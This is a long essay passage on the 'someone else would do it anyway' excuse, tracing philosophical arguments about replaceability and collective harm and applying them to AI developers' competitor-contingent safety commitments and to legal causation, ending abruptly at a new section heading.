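People who work on a dangerous technology can often say truthfully that someone else would take the job if they refused it. The philosopher Bernard Williams gives a well-known example in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the post will certainly go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably push the research along faster.

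### George's reasons for and against

*Consequentialism* is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. On this view, George should take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly.

George's case is stronger than the usual excuse, which is only that taking part makes no difference. By accepting the job, he would slow the research, provided the other chemist is likely enough to take it if he declines. The same condition applied to the careful company discussed earlier. If George would advance the research by 60 units a year and the other chemist by 100, the chance of replacement must be above 60%.

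Consequentialism also makes George responsible for what the other chemist does if George refuses, because it considers only the outcome, regardless of who causes it. Williams calls this *negative responsibility*, the idea that people are as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they do themselves.

A utilitarian who dislikes this conclusion might point to George's distress at doing such work, or to the bad example he would set. Williams thinks neither helps, because if taking the job is otherwise best, guilt about it is irrational by utilitarian standards and should count for little or nothing, and George is too obscure for many people to follow his example.

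Williams's own objection is about *integrity*. George may have built his life around his opposition to these weapons. Under utilitarianism, he must set that commitment aside because another man's plans have changed the calculation. Williams thinks this cuts George off from the convictions behind his actions and treats him as a channel between everyone's wishes and the best total outcome.

Williams does not say that people should always keep to their commitments. In his companion example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives when their captain tells a traveller called Jim that if he kills one captive himself, the other nineteen will go free. If Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will kill all twenty. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, but he denies that this is obvious. By refusing, Jim would fail to prevent nineteen deaths, but he would not make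 Pedro fire.

The objection explains why George has a reason to refuse that his rival lacks. It doesn't settle how much harm a person may let happen for the sake of a commitment, and the contrast with Jim suggests that the stakes matter. If the keener chemist's work would kill thousands of people who would live if George took the job, George's position looks much more like Jim's. The objection also gives a reason to refuse only to people who already oppose the work. A chemist with no qualms about weapons betrays no commitment by taking the job, so if it is wrong for him, it must be for some other reason.

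### One bean from each plate

Jonathan Glover's paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) separates the claim that someone else will do it from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. To test the second claim, he imagines 100 armed bandits raiding a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. A week later the bandits plan another raid but have moral doubts. Each plate holds 100 beans, and nobody can taste the difference one bean makes, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers lose their whole lunch again, but every bandit leaves believing that he has harmed nobody.

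Glover thinks the bandits are wrong to count a loss too small to notice as no loss at all. He proposes a *principle of divisibility*. If 100 acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. A bandit who takes one bean from each of 100 plates has therefore done as much harm as he did the week before.

The principle applies only where harm is a matter of degree. It doesn't apply to elections, because a candidate who wins by one vote wins completely, and a vote that doesn't change the result contributes no fraction of a victory. Glover also hesitates to apply it to someone who keeps a heater on during a power shortage when everyone else saves electricity. If the total effect never becomes noticeable, he is inclined to say this person does no harm.

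Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, replaces the bandits with torturers. In the "Bad Old Days", each of 1,000 torturers had one victim and turned a switch on that victim's machine 1,000 times. No single turn was noticeable, but together they caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the 1,000 machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

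Parfit gives two explanations for why these "Harmless Torturers" still do wrong. The first relies on his belief that a pain can become worse by an amount too small to notice. If so, each torturer inflicts as much suffering as before but spreads it over more victims. Because many people reject this belief, he prefers the second explanation, which doesn't depend on it. An act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone harms nobody. On this account, the torturers are mistaken to judge each act alone. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts Parfit's conclusion but finds his main arguments for it highly questionable, including the one about unnoticeable pain.

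Judging acts as a set also deals with overdetermination. Suppose X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither made a difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit says both did, because together they killed him. He defines the responsible group as the smallest one whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which keeps bystanders out.

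This reasoning would apply to two companies that both release the same dangerous model. It is harder to apply to George, because X and Y both fired, whereas the other chemist was only willing to take the job. If George accepts, there is no second harmful act to combine with his. George and his colleagues do form a group, but if all of them are replaceable, the research might continue even if they all refused. The smallest group that could have stopped it would then include chemists who never worked at the laboratory.

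### What George could change by refusing

Glover looks at the side effects of refusing rather than using the principle of divisibility against someone in George's position. A chemist who turns down weapons work can look for more useful research, while the others competing for the post probably don't choose their work for its usefulness. Colleagues who respect him may think slightly less of weapons research. He can also campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite.

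Taking the job may also do less obvious harm. Glover considers a scientist who takes it planning to work as slowly as he can without being fired. He has to deceive his colleagues every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. He may also come to despise himself, even if he still thinks his reasons were good, and people who have lost their self-respect find it harder to behave well in general.

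Glover uses the term *spirals* for side effects that grow because the number of people who do something affects how many do it next, as when investors sell a currency because others are selling. An early refusal may therefore have an impact beyond its direct effect if others hear of it and follow. When Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, he agreed to hide his reasons, which removed most of the chance that others would follow him.

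Glover and Williams differ over how much this matters. Williams thought George's example would influence almost nobody, and Glover concedes that side effects are not always a strong enough reason to refuse the job. A chemist with little influence, a large family to support and no prospect of other useful work might be justified in taking it. According to Pomona College's course notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Glover worried that people would use bad versions of the argument to excuse terrible behaviour, and suggested keeping the idea "esoteric", known only to a few. Keeping it secret would be difficult now, and the excuse was already popular before philosophers examined it.

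### A small chance of a large harm

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues that many acts that seem to make no difference have a small chance of making a large one. Suppose an act has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a harm of 1,000 units. Its *expected harm*, the chance multiplied by the size of the harm, is 1 unit. If the person who does it gains only half a unit, a consequentialist should condemn it, even though it would do no damage 999 times out of 1,000.

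His main example is a butcher who orders 25 more factory-farmed chickens whenever he has sold 25. A shopper who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 birds, so buying one chicken causes one more to suffer in expectation. Whether a shopper actually makes a difference depends on the day's total. If shoppers buy exactly 25 chickens, any one of them could have prevented the order by staying away. If they buy 67, no single shopper could have changed the order, because the butcher would order 50 chickens whether he sold 66 or 67.

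If a shopper knows that the others will buy exactly 66, a 67th purchase will not cause any extra suffering. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist then has no objection to it, apart from its possible influence on other people. His argument therefore relies on uncertainty and does not apply to someone who knows enough about what others will do.

He also denies that Parfit's torturers could exist as described. If we asked a victim at every setting of the machine, from 0 to 1,000, whether he was in pain, the victim would say no at 0 and yes at 1,000. His answer must change somewhere, and the switch that changes it makes a noticeable difference. Every torturer therefore has some chance of making that difference.

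*Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh, 2023) summarises the philosopher Julia Nefsky's objection to Kagan's argument. The argument resembles an old puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, yet removing them all does. Nefsky thinks the boundary between more and less pain may be vague in the same way, with no single switch that crosses it. She regards the puzzle as unsolved, and therefore a poor basis for proving that some switch must matter.

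### When buffers absorb the difference

Even where sharp thresholds exist, the chance of reaching one may be far smaller than Kagan assumes. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, gives the example of Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One more sale could in principle trigger 5,000 extra shirts, but the chance is far below 1 in 5,000 because sales never come close to 18,000.

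In the earlier calculation, a buffer like this might cut the chance of triggering the 1,000-unit harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The expected harm would then fall from 1 unit to 0.01, and a benefit of half a unit would be fifty times the expected harm. Budolfson thinks real supply chains have many such buffers. For instance, shops sell out-of-date meat to pet-food makers, and when prices are bad for ranchers, many feed their cattle less before they reduce their herds.

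Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, reply with market data. They cite an estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farmers would raise about 760,000 more. The figure is below a million because extra demand raises the price, which puts off some other buyers. Each purchase therefore adds about 0.76 chickens on average. If some purchases have almost no expected effect, others must have an expected effect above 0.76. A shopper with no reason to think her own purchase is unusually ineffective should expect it to add roughly 0.76 chickens.

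They also test an example that the philosopher Andrew Chignell designed to have a strong buffer. A restaurant chain orders a million chickens a month and cuts the order by 5,000 only if sales fall below 19.9 million sandwiches. Sales have stayed between 19.9 and 20 million every month for ten years, so the chance that one sandwich matters is well below 1 in 100,000. They calculate that buying one chicken's worth of sandwiches still causes farmers to raise more than 0.08 extra chickens in expectation. Buying the sandwiches would therefore still be wrong if a chicken's suffering outweighed the pleasure of eating them by more than about 12 to 1. The effect would be smaller if sales had been steady for much longer.

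*When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020), an online essay, points out that buffers also weaken the case for acting together. Suppose a supplier can absorb a fall of up to 2,000 sales without changing its orders. Neither one person who stops buying nor 500 who stop together would achieve anything, so the verdicts on the individual and the group agree. This is a good reply when there are too few potential participants to overcome the buffer. It is weaker when 5,000 people would join, because the group would then succeed even though each member could still correctly expect to make no difference.

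Isaacs and colleagues have the stronger argument when a shopper knows little about the supply chain, but Budolfson's is stronger for someone with good evidence of a buffer. In dangerous technologies, such evidence is easiest to find for small contributors. For example, a laboratory with spare staff can lose one engineer and still meet its deadline. The dispute matters much less in a race between three AI companies, because each contributes a large part of the hazard.

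### Why expected harm does not settle George's case

None of these calculations helps if a substitute is certain to appear. Venkatesh distinguishes acts with tiny effects from acts that someone else would otherwise do, which he calls *pre-emption*. George's work could greatly affect the weapons programme, but if an equally productive chemist would otherwise do the same work, George's acceptance makes no expected difference, however large the harm or sharp the thresholds.

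Pre-emption is common in markets. A clothing manufacturer that treats its workers better may lose its orders to a harsher competitor, so working conditions stay the same overall. Where a government caps carbon emissions and lets companies trade permits, a household that cuts its emissions may only free permits for someone else. Venkatesh does not think replacement is usually complete, because some emissions need no permit and some fuel may stay in the ground. He concludes that consequentialists who want to condemn fully replaceable acts must revise their theory, perhaps by paying more attention to politics and collective action.

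### Wrongdoing that makes no difference

Other philosophers have tried to explain what is wrong with taking part without showing that the participant makes a difference.

Nefsky adapts another of Parfit's examples, in which 10,000 people each have a pint of water and 10,000 men are suffering from thirst in the desert. A cart will share out whatever water people pour into it. One pint gives each man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, which he cannot feel, yet someone who adds a pint seems to help. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome if it could be part of the cause and if the outcome might still fail to occur partly because too few people act that way. At the start, the men might go thirsty because too few people contribute, so each pint can help.

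A critic can ask why anyone should make a sacrifice to help if the men would feel exactly the same without that help. The account also provides little basis for objecting to a replaceable chemist. If a qualified substitute is always available, the weapons programme cannot fail for lack of chemists, so George's work is superfluous by Nefsky's test. Her account is more useful for people deciding whether to join a campaign against the programme, as long as the campaign could still succeed or fail.

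Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) bases responsibility on what people intend to take part in. In one of his examples, the 1945 bombing of Dresden, hundreds of aircraft attacked the city, and no single crew could have saved it by staying home. Kutz holds that each airman is still accountable for the destruction, because he intentionally did his part in a joint attack. By the same reasoning, George would share responsibility for the laboratory's weapons even if someone else would have taken his place.

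Budolfson argues that an act's lack of effect also undermines some claims of complicity. If a purchase does not change a farm's revenue, the buyer has not benefited the farm and so cannot be complicit by supporting it. This objection doesn't apply to Kutz's version, which depends on intention instead of benefit. But Kutz's version only covers what people must answer for, not what they should do. A chemist who takes the job to keep a more dangerous person out is as much a participant as that person would have been. If refusing would lead to more deaths, avoiding complicity does little for the people who die. The account is also harder to apply where there is no joint project. Millions of drivers pollute the air, but few intend to do their part in polluting it.

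A third approach is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. If all chemists worked on chemical weapons, the results would be terrible, so no chemist should. But the philosopher David Lyons showed that the answer depends on how one describes the act. As Glover explains, George's choice, fully described, is to accept weapons work that an equally qualified person would otherwise do. If everyone in that position accepted, the outcome would be no worse than if George alone did, so the test gives the same answer as looking at his act by itself.

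Some philosophers respond by restricting which facts about other people can be included in the description of an act. Glover objects that this can lead to disaster, because a country that ignored how its rivals would respond might disarm alone and be destroyed. Kagan raises a more general doubt about *rule consequentialism*, which judges acts by the rules that would work best if everyone followed them. He objects that rule consequentialism condemns an act that has no bad results, and so gives up the idea that an act's results determine whether it is right.

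The test works better when people reason alike, as the ten people deciding whether to release GPT-2 might. But the man who would replace George does not share his scruples, so George can't assume that his own refusal is evidence of what the other man would choose.

Fairness is another reason to do one's part. Glover contrasts someone who stops helping to push a car, and so makes the others push harder, with someone who doesn't vote and burdens nobody. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) sets out the reply that leaving others to do the work is unfair even if it doesn't add to their work. That seems right when people benefit from an arrangement that others keep up. It could apply to a laboratory that ignores a moratorium its rivals are observing, but not to George, who has no such arrangement to exploit.

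### Three claims in one excuse

"Someone else would do it anyway" usually combines the claims that the outcome is fixed, that the substitute would be no better, and that the person who takes part therefore bears no blame. Each claim needs a different kind of support.

To show that refusing would not change the outcome, a person needs evidence that someone else is both willing and able to do the work, soon enough and well enough to make no difference. Earlier cases can help, but they need careful reading. Project Maven, for example, continued after Google left, but possibly in a different form. The person should also consider what they would do with their time after refusing, and whether others would refuse too.

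Judging whether a substitute would be better or worse means comparing how fast the two would work, what precautions they would take and which tasks they would refuse. George has almost no evidence for this comparison, because everything he knows about his rival comes from the older chemist, who wants George to take the job. AI companies that say a less careful competitor would take their place have a related problem, because they are judging their own caution.

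People often claim both that they make no difference and that a worse person would replace them. These claims conflict, because if a worse person would do more damage, then who does the work affects the outcome. Someone who takes a job to keep a worse candidate out is claiming to make a difference, and should be able to say what they are doing differently.

Evidence that someone else would have done the same thing cannot by itself show that a participant is blameless. That conclusion also needs the moral premise that people deserve blame only for making things worse, and the case of X and Y is a strong reason to reject that premise. Glover adds that someone will always be found to work as a hired killer or to run a gas chamber. Few people would accept the excuse from someone in either job, even if a replacement really were waiting.

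Still, replaceable participants are not all equally guilty. If George had good evidence that he was holding back a dangerous programme, he might be right to take the job, though he would still have to answer for what he did there. His conduct would also show whether he really took it to keep a rival out. If he did, he would work no faster than he had to, leave if the rival lost interest, and welcome a ban that closed the laboratory. Someone who would stay even without a rival has other motives for taking part.

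The same reasoning has to apply to good deeds. Parfit imagines a person who can save either J's life or K's arm and knows that somebody else will save J. This person should save K's arm, because J will live either way. Anyone who denies responsibility for a harm because others would have caused it should therefore also give up credit for benefits that others would have provided.

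## Should a company's safety limits depend on what its rivals do?

Like the chemist George, an AI company can argue that if it held back, someone with fewer scruples would carry on. Several leading developers have included versions of this argument in their policies on catastrophic risk. Some let a company relax its precautions if a competitor doesn't take them. In others, the company commits to certain precautions only if competitors take them too.

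### What a limit is measured against

An *absolute limit* caps the risk from a company's model, regardless of what other companies have released. A limit on *marginal risk* caps only what a release adds to the risk from models already available. A *competitor-contingent commitment* is a promise that applies only if competitors behave in a certain way, for example by taking the same precaution.

Suppose a new model would create a 4% risk of disaster if it were the only one of its kind. A rival's model already on the market creates a 3.5% risk, mostly through the same kinds of misuse, so the release would raise the total from 3.5% to 4%. An absolute limit of 2% forbids the release. A marginal limit of 1 percentage point allows it, because the release adds only half a point. So does a promise to stay below 2% as long as every rival does, because this rival is already above 2%.

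Marginal risk resembles counterfactual impact, but it is usually calculated with the other companies' behaviour held fixed. If the release adds half a point of risk itself and prompts the rival to launch a stronger model that adds one more point, the company's counterfactual impact is 1.5 points, three times the figure it used to justify the release.

### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

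Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other AI company had a published policy of this kind. It specified the safeguards that each level of AI capability would need, and Anthropic committed to pausing if the safeguards were not ready in time.

These earlier promises had an exception, although Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes them as applying whether or not other developers did the same. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its safeguards in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version, of October 2024, widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds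 without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made competitors' behaviour central to the policy. Anthropic cited a *collective action problem*, similar to the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

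The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two are similar for AI that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. They differ more for AI that could replace the few experts able to design new weapons. Anthropic recommends security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers for such AI, but promises only to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use. It says it cannot guarantee safety on its own for AI that could automate research.

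Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic has reversed its default. It used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. The reversal matters most when nobody knows how careful competitors are, because Anthropic would previously have kept the strong safeguards in that case and would now keep the weaker ones.

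### What triggers the commitments about competitors

Appendix A of version 3.4, "Commitments Related to Competitors", describes three situations.

| Situation | Trigger | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
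| Competitors are careful | There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay development and release until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

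"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. It is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed or is about to, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In the autumn of 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks, a figure Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Both promises to delay therefore probably did not yet apply.

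Neither promise covers a careless competitor that is close behind, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. This gap matters because the leading companies have been close together, and a single careless one is enough to release Anthropic from the promise to match the others. If four competitors each had an independent 70% chance of being able to prove their caution, all four would do so only 24% of the time.

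If every company promised only to match careful competitors, all of them could stay careless without breaking that promise. Anthropic's unconditional plans therefore matter, even though they are modest. The company also remains free to pause in any other circumstances, as Anthropic (2026) clarified in April after readers found the wording unclear.

Version 3.4 has separate rules for arguments about marginal risk. They apply if Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to it. The company must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, must both approve.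 Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms. However, the rules set no level of total risk at which the company has to stop.

### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta say

Like Anthropic's older policy, OpenAI's starts from the company's own standard and allows an exception. According to OpenAI's *Updating our preparedness framework*, from April 2025, the company may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has really changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

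OpenAI's trigger is narrower than the one in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, because a competitor must have released something, not merely be on track to build it. But the last condition, staying more protective than the competitor, gives only weak protection when the competitor is very careless. Suppose one developer's safeguards stop 90% of dangerous requests and a competitor's stop 20%. The first developer could drop to 30% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would then prevent such a large drop, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

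The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, and said that Google's adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic drew much the same distinction a year later. Google's clause was looser than OpenAI's because it did not specify what event would release the company or what minimum safeguards would remain.

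The most serious category in Meta's 2025 framework covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, meaning one that people could not bring about by other available means. On a natural reading, an unchanged model could leave that category because a competitor had released something equally dangerous.

### How small permitted increases add up

Suppose the total risk of disaster is 5%, and three companies each refuse to release any model that would add more than 1 percentage point to it. Each company then releases four models that each add exactly 1 point. Total risk rises by 12 points, to 17%, although every release was within the limit. This can happen because each release raises the baseline used to judge the next.

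| Rule | Releases allowed | Final risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each release may add 1 point to the current total | 12 | 17% |
| Each company may add 1 point in all | 3 | 8% |
| The total may not exceed 10% | 5 | 10% |

The rule in the last row prevents the ratchet, but only five of the twelve releases fit under the cap, so each company has a reason to release early before its competitors use up the allowance. A cap on the total therefore also needs a way to divide the allowance among companies.

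The 12-point rise depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the baseline moves as new models are released. If the companies had to compare each new model with what was available before any of the twelve, the second release would exceed the limit.

The example also assumes that the risks add up instead of overlapping. If the three companies release near-copies of each other's models in each round, the second and third copies may add almost nothing, and the total would rise by about 4 points. The example assumes, too, that nothing lowers the risk between releases. If better defences removed 3 points in every round, the total would return to 5% each time. Finally, it assumes that the companies use their whole allowance every time and never withdraw an old model. Real companies could add less risk than this, but they could also add more, because nobody can measure a 1-point change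 in the risk of catastrophe. A company that underestimates each addition by half would add 2 points at a time while believing it was within the limit.

METR's Chris Painter raised a similar worry about version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. He called it "frog-boiling", after the story of a frog that stays in slowly heated water because it never notices a moment to jump out. If each report describes slightly more danger than the last, there may be no clear moment to stop, which a threshold that requires a pause would provide. Anthropic's reports offer some protection because they appear every three to six months and must estimate the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. Readers could therefore see the risk rising, but somebody would still have to decide when it was too high.

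A marginal test is most reasonable when people already have the alternative and nobody can take it back. If anyone can download an open-weight model that gives the same dangerous help and is at least as easy and cheap to misuse, withholding a new model protects people very little. The test is much weaker when the alternative is a competitor's closed model, because the competitor could still add safeguards or withdraw it. Two companies could each cite the other's model to justify leaving their own unprotected, as in the example of ten people who each release GPT-2. The test also works poorly for the first model to reach a new level of danger, because its release may lead other companies to release theirs sooner.

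### Is a conditional promise better than one the company might break?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends it partly on practical grounds. Williams and Freund summarise his argument as follows: Anthropic's present safeguards took great effort to build, the highest security standard is not currently achievable, and sufficient regulation looks unlikely. He thinks that if Anthropic alone promised to meet such standards, it would have to either break its promise or fall behind.

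Anthropic also argues that the old policy gave it a reason to overlook danger, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Events just before the change make this concern believable. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic published a report on the model's risk of sabotage anyway, and version 3.0 then replaced the threshold with a higher one. The timing fits both a defender's view that Anthropic was repairing a badly designed rule and a critic's view that it was removing a limit as it came close to reaching it.

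Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old promise, and they think being honest about that is better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow. They also value the new reports, particularly because these cover models that only the company's staff use. They remain concerned that Anthropic largely assesses its own performance and that other companies may weaken their promises without becoming more open in return. They add that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for binding rules than it has.

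Williams and Freund's argument for honesty is strongest if the company would certainly have broken its promise. Even a promise with a one-in-three chance of being kept offers some protection. They also accept that breaking it openly would warn the public in a way that another risk report might not. Anthropic's later actions also complicate their prediction. Without any commitment to pause, it suspended some of its riskier training in the summer of 2026, and in November it announced a delay of at least six weeks to the early training of its next model. A company can evidently pause for weeks without having promised to, but the old promise was meant for a harder case, in which the safeguards are still not ready after several months and competitors are moving ahead.

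Anthropic's claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe also needs more support than its policy provides. In Gan's model, one company holding back on its own lowers the risk considerably, though the model doesn't account for differences in how careful the companies are.

### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the Center's charges include Anthropic's February decision to drop unilateral commitments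 to pause.

More than 1,000 people have signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. They include Judea Pearl and Christopher Kutz, whose work on causation and complicity is covered in earlier sections. The signatories agree on the criticism but not on a remedy, since some want AI development to stop and others want it to go faster.

The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is accurate for future safeguards, but version 3.0 did not lower existing ones. The word "quietly" is less fair to the February change, since Anthropic announced the rewrite, explained its reasons and kept a public record of the differences. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the Center also alleges the company tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered similar criticism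 in October, before the statement appeared. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's examples of costly choices the company made for safety included supporting SB 53, a California AI safety law, and delaying its Mythos model.

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei (2026) set out the broader case for the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that a careful developer can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without that developer, because it publishes safety methods and pressures others to match its practices. He accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field.

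The statement compares Anthropic's conduct with its own warnings and promises, whereas Amodei compares the actual world with one without Anthropic. Both could be right, because a company can be the best available developer and still be too dangerous. Testing Amodei's claim would require estimating how much Anthropic has sped up its competitors and how much safer it has made them. The Center's claim that Anthropic's focus on coding has advanced self-improving AI more aggressively than any other company bears on the speedup, but neither side estimates the net effect.

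### Who decides whether competitors are close?

Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions in Appendix A hold, and it admits that it will often lack the information to do so. The policy does not define "soon" or "significant lead". According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have to delay a highly capable model if a competitor's were four months behind.

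The company also has reasons to describe its competitive position differently to different audiences. Investors like to hear that it is ahead, and the Center for AI Safety, in criticizing the company, quotes its claim to them that faster development was "strengthening our leadership position." But the more clearly the company leads, the more Appendix A requires it to wait. Holding it to the same description of its position with investors and under Appendix A would be a useful check, although competitors may be close to building a highly capable model even if the company leads commercially.

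Evaluators who work inside the companies could provide better evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators employee-like access, and they had begun work by November. An evaluator inside one company can check whether that company keeps its promises but cannot tell how careful its competitors are. To judge that, the evaluator would need access to several companies and permission to compare them. Version 3.4 says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must justify their safety and whether their arguments are good enough.

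The same difficulty affects the delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November. Tech Trenches, a critical blog, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check the new one. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help build more capable ones, but it wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. The wait it will adopt alone is therefore about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept under a common rule.

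### Do competitors copy promises and exceptions?

Competitors seem to copy promises. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first. Anthropic's example was not the only cause, since governments also contributed: at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. Amodei says good practices also spread through recruitment. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. This is believable for practices that attract staff, though Amodei has more reason than anyone to believe it. A long pause that makes a company lose its lead would be much harder to spread this way.

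Exceptions may spread as well. Anthropic widened its footnote about careless competitors in October 2024, Google added a conditional clause in February 2025, OpenAI added one in April, and Anthropic made its policy more conditional in 2026. Each company's exception may have made the next one easier, but all three faced the same competition and could have reached the same idea separately. The sequence does show that Anthropic's 2026 change did not abandon an unconditional standard that its main competitors still upheld.

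Withdrawing a promise can also make later promises less effective. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them think its commitment to pause was firmer than it was. A competitor deciding whether to slow down would have the same doubt about Anthropic's promises, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether each rival slows down depends on whether it expects the other to do so. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors can therefore influence them only if they believe it would delay a model that was ready to sell.

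## Whom does the law hold responsible when many contributed?

A company that abandons a voluntary safety promise may lose people's trust, but it usually owes nobody money for that alone. If its product injures someone, a court can hold it *liable*, which means it must pay compensation. The victim generally has to show that the company acted wrongfully or sold a defective product, and that this caused the injury. Proving the cause is especially hard when several actors contributed.

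### Two fires and one house

Courts in the English-speaking world normally start with the *but-for test* described earlier, asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In a civil case, the victim only has to show that, more likely than not, it would not have happened.

Suppose two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have been enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, courts always hold both people liable in such cases, and they almost always hold a careless person liable even if the other fire was natural. If courts applied the but-for test, they would find that neither person caused the loss, because it is overdetermined, and the owner would get nothing.

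The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test, which gives the same answer. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions. Together with conditions such as dry timber and the absence of firefighters, the first fire was enough to burn the house without the second. Those other conditions would not have been enough without the first fire, so the first fire is a cause. The same reasoning makes the second fire a cause. But if the first fire had destroyed the house before the second arrived, only the first would be a cause, because the second fire's set would not include a house to burn and so would not be sufficient.

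Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, says that academics generally accept the test and that courts increasingly accept it once they learn of it, though he is not a neutral judge of its popularity. The test also relies on general laws about which conditions are enough to produce a result, and such laws exist for fire and timber but not for how a rival company would have reacted to a product launch.

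Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, separate the question of who caused an injury from the question of who should pay for it. One reason not to make a defendant pay is that the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway through something for which nobody was legally responsible. A company that says a competitor would have sold the same dangerous product cannot easily use this exception, since the competitor's sale would presumably have been wrongful too. The competitor owes nothing for a product it never sold. The law is therefore fairly clear that the person who did the harm must pay for it, even if someone else would otherwise have done it.

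### When nobody knows which company did it

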